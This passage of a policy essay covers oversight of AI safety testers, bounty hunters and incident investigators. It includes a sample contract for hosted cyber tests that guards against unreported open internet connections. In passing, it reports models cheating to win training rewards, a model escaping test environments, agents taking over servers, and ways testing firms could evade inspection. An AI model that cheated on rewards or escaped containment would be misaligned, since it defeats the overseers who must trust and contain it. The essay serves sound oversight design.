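| Incident investigation | In-house | Investigators from another department who report to the board, and a second search | Anthropic's first search, which missed an incident |
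| | Contracted | Guaranteed access to records, and no say for the developer over the next assignment | METR's statement about what influenced its drafting |

Alignment assessment during training shows how cheap monitoring can fail when people review the alerts. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. It stopped changing them for about a month in April and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for faults such as rewards that a model could win by cheating. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alerts as false alarms, keeping flawed exercises in training for longer. A reviewer with a long queue saves time by dismissing an alert and seldom hears about it again. Having a colleague recheck a random one in five dismissals would make careless ones riskier for the reviewer.

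A bounty hunter needs less supervision because she must produce an attack that others can repeat. But she has an incentive to look for easy finds, and may submit ten rewordings of one attack. A developer could pay $20,000 for a new kind of attack and $500 for a variation. It would then save money by calling new attacks variations, so someone other than the developer should judge them. Employees who build a safeguard should not earn bounties for breaking it, because they could leave a weakness in place and collect on it later. An unclaimed bounty gives little assurance, since perhaps nobody tried to claim it.

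Some outsiders find weaknesses without a bounty. METR, which works unpaid, found new ones when it and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's agent monitoring in the summer, and in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier in 2026. Researchers who choose this career may be unusually motivated, so a developer should not expect the same from every supplier.

An incident investigation depends heavily on how much the investigators are allowed to see. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned remedies from their review. It first planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, and it supplied a fuller set of transcripts after they reported gaps. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its own four incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. It covers transcripts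 from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it thinks necessary.

METR took no fee from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the models, worth about $400,000. In a footnote, METR disclosed that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in the future, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions. The disclosure is unusually direct evidence that an unpaid investigator can feel pressure. A guaranteed right to investigate the next incident would address that pressure, but a holdback would not.

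### A contract for a hosted cyber test

Suppose a developer hires a firm to test whether the developer's models can attack practice networks on the firm's machines. The firm runs ten rounds a year at $100,000 each. Before each round, it can spend $2,000 to verify that the environment has no internet connection, which cuts the chance of running the round with an open connection from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The figures are invented.

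| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Inspection | The developer's engineer inspects the environment before the first round and after every change. The firm verifies before each round that it is closed. The deadline for results starts only then. |
| Repeat checks | After each round, a draw gives a 30 per cent chance that independent engineers will check its network log and rerun some of its tasks. |
| Holdback | A third party holds $200,000 of the yearly fee until 12 months after the last round. The firm forfeits it all if the engineers find an open connection that the firm did not report, whether or not it knew. Otherwise the money goes to the firm automatically, provided it has handed over complete logs. |
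| Near misses | The firm must report an open connection within 24 hours of the end of the round, even if no model used it. The report costs it none of the holdback and cannot count against renewal. The firm repeats the affected round at its own expense, about $70,000, whoever found the fault. |
| Insurance | The firm carries $10 million of cover for harm to outsiders and pays the first $100,000 of each claim itself. |
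| Reporting line | The firm sends every fault report to the developer's head of security and to the board's safety committee at the same time. The product team has no say over the holdback or renewal. |

The sums depend on each other. Verification reduces the chance of an open connection by 4.5 percentage points. For a firm that reports its faults, this saves 4.5 per cent of $70,000, or $3,150 a round, which is more than the $2,000 that verification costs. If the developer paid for the repeat, the firm could skip verification and report its faults at no cost to itself.

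But the firm might hide a fault to avoid paying $70,000 for the repeat. If a check found the fault, the firm would pay for the repeat and lose the holdback, a total of $270,000. With a 30 per cent chance of a check, hiding the fault costs $81,000 on average, so the firm does better to report it. At the 20 per cent rate in Gujarat, hiding it would cost only $54,000 on average. A developer that checked this rarely would have to hold back at least $280,000 to remove the incentive to hide faults.

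The inspection clause guards against the kind of misunderstanding that Anthropic and Irregular had about internet access. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to let the model look for a way out before a test begins, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape under close supervision. The firm could get round the clause by showing the engineer one environment and using another. To prevent this, the engineer can record a digital fingerprint of the inspected configuration, which changes if anyone alters the files, and compare it with the fingerprint of the configuration in use. If the inspection counted towards a deadline as short as Irregular's, the developer as well as the firm would want to keep it brief.

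Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. But after the incidents it cut off access for all the models it tests, and planned to restore it only with a new containment process, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The contract could keep the test environment closed except for a written list of addresses. The firm should compare the names of its fictional targets with real websites before every round, because somebody may have registered a matching name since the last one.

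The repeat checks guard against a firm that skips verification or stops testing early. Checking network logs for an open connection is quicker than reading transcripts, since each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A firm might discard the log to hide a fault, so the contract should treat a missing log as an unreported fault. The engineers could also become lenient if they wanted work from the firm or the developer, so the board's committee should appoint them for a fixed term during which neither company can dismiss them.

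The holdback gives the firm a reason to report faults that it might otherwise hide. The independent engineers decide whether the firm left a fault unreported, and any forfeited money should go to people harmed by the tests or to a fund for safety research, so that the developer gains nothing by exaggerating a fault. Once the firm has lost the whole sum, the clause gives it little reason to report further faults, so the developer should then be free to end the contract.

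Under the near-miss clause, the firm might wait to see whether the engineers choose a round before it admits a fault, so the draw should come after the 24 hours are over. The firm might also hide one serious fault among dozens of trivial reports. A short form whose first question is whether the environment had an outside connection would make that harder.

The insurance is meant to compensate victims, who have no contract with either company and whose losses could far exceed the holdback. A firm could meet the requirement with a cheap policy that excludes harm by AI systems, or get the developer to refund the $100,000. The contract should rule out both. If the insurer never examines the firm's precautions, the policy will compensate victims but do little to prevent the next break-in.

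The reporting line guards against a product manager who would rather deal with a fault after the launch. Transluce has a similar route to the board committee at OpenAI. This protection is weaker if the firm calls the product team first, because the two may agree that the fault was too small to report, and next year's budget may depend on that call. The repeat checks are the main protection, because the engineers can find a fault that both companies chose not to record.

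The developer can't tell from any of these clauses whether the firm is good at drawing out a model's abilities, so it should also send the firm models with planted weaknesses. Nobody has tried this combination of clauses on AI testing.

### When management is the wrong principal

The reinsurance rule fails if management is the source of the moral hazard. Suppose a further two-week test would prevent $20 million of harm on average. The developer would bear only $1 million of that harm and would lose $5 million in sales from the delay, so management would prefer to skip the test. Even if management could observe its safety team perfectly and at no cost, it would get the amount of testing it wanted, which is too little for everyone else.

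Reinsurers have less of this problem. A reinsurer monitors an insurer to reduce losses that the reinsurer would have to pay, so it wants the insurer to be careful. The managers in the example would pay only a twentieth of the loss. The rule correctly predicts that they can monitor employees cheaply, but it does not show that they should do the monitoring.

When a team is easy to monitor, managers can also use the monitoring to suppress a finding. A manager who can read draft reports and internal messages may learn of an unwelcome result before anyone has written it up, and can see which employees talk to outside assessors. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, described the message to staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next", in a post reproduced by The Indian Express. OpenAI disputes this, but employees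 who believe Wang will be more careful about what they write down.

The objection applies less when a failure would hurt the company itself. Managers don't want thieves to steal a model or agents to take over their servers, and they have commercial reasons to want a model that does its tasks instead of faking them. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was cheating to earn rewards. Management can reasonably oversee its own team on problems like these. But management is a poor overseer when a finding would delay a launch and most of the harm would fall on outsiders, as when a model could help someone make biological weapons.

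A developer's board can most easily take over as principal because it has legal authority over the company and access to the same records. But directors have little time, so a board committee overseeing safety testing needs a few staff of its own to read a random sample of raw findings instead of a summary. It also needs a say in testers' pay and dismissal. The three OpenAI researchers wrote to the company's safety committees only after losing their jobs. If dismissals needed the committee's approval, it would hear both sides while the employee still had access to the evidence.

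Directors only partly solve the problem, because they may hold shares and usually have a duty to the company. In the example, they too might reject a $5 million delay that would avoid $1 million in losses. A board helps more when executives hide a risk from the company than when the company knowingly accepts a risk to others.

For a regulator, in-house and contracted teams are largely alike, because neither is affiliated with the regulator and both depend on the developer. Under the reinsurance rule, it would rely on losses, through fines and liability, but the largest losses are too rare and too large for that to be enough. A regulator therefore also needs legal rights that make the work easier to monitor, such as the right to see records and interview staff in private. It could also assign assessors and pay them from a levy on developers, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

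A record of incidents would help a regulator decide where to look. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and the most serious ones to be investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers or at least with their review. A regulator could require the log, investigate after certain entries, and penalize developers more heavily for incidents they concealed. It would have to act on what it found, since plants in Gujarat cut their pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. A government counting on AI companies for growth or military strength may not want to hear bad news about them.

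The contract for cyber tests would need changes too. The firm would report faults to the regulator and the developer at the same time, and the regulator would appoint the engineers who do the repeat checks. The developer could no longer waive an inspection, even if the firm agreed.

The public can neither inspect the work nor sign a contract, so it depends on what assessors are allowed to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. This is reassuring about Anthropic's handling of the draft, but readers cannot tell whether worry about a veto made the reviewers write more cautiously. METR's footnote about the Hugging Face report suggests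 that such worries can affect a draft.

Anthropic redacted much more of METR's later report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them, and other experts might have read the evidence differently. When evidence is this ambiguous, a second assessor with the same access would help the public more than further assurances from the first.

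An outside reviewer with limited publication rights can still publish findings that the company would not welcome. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An in-house team could have reached the same conclusion, but the public would have heard of it only if management had chosen to publish it.

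Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, but they still need the developer's permission to assess it again. Assessing several developers together may reduce this dependence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one pilot, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models. If one of them refused next time, its absence would be obvious. But participation was voluntary, and if all four refused, only a law could make them readmit the assessors.
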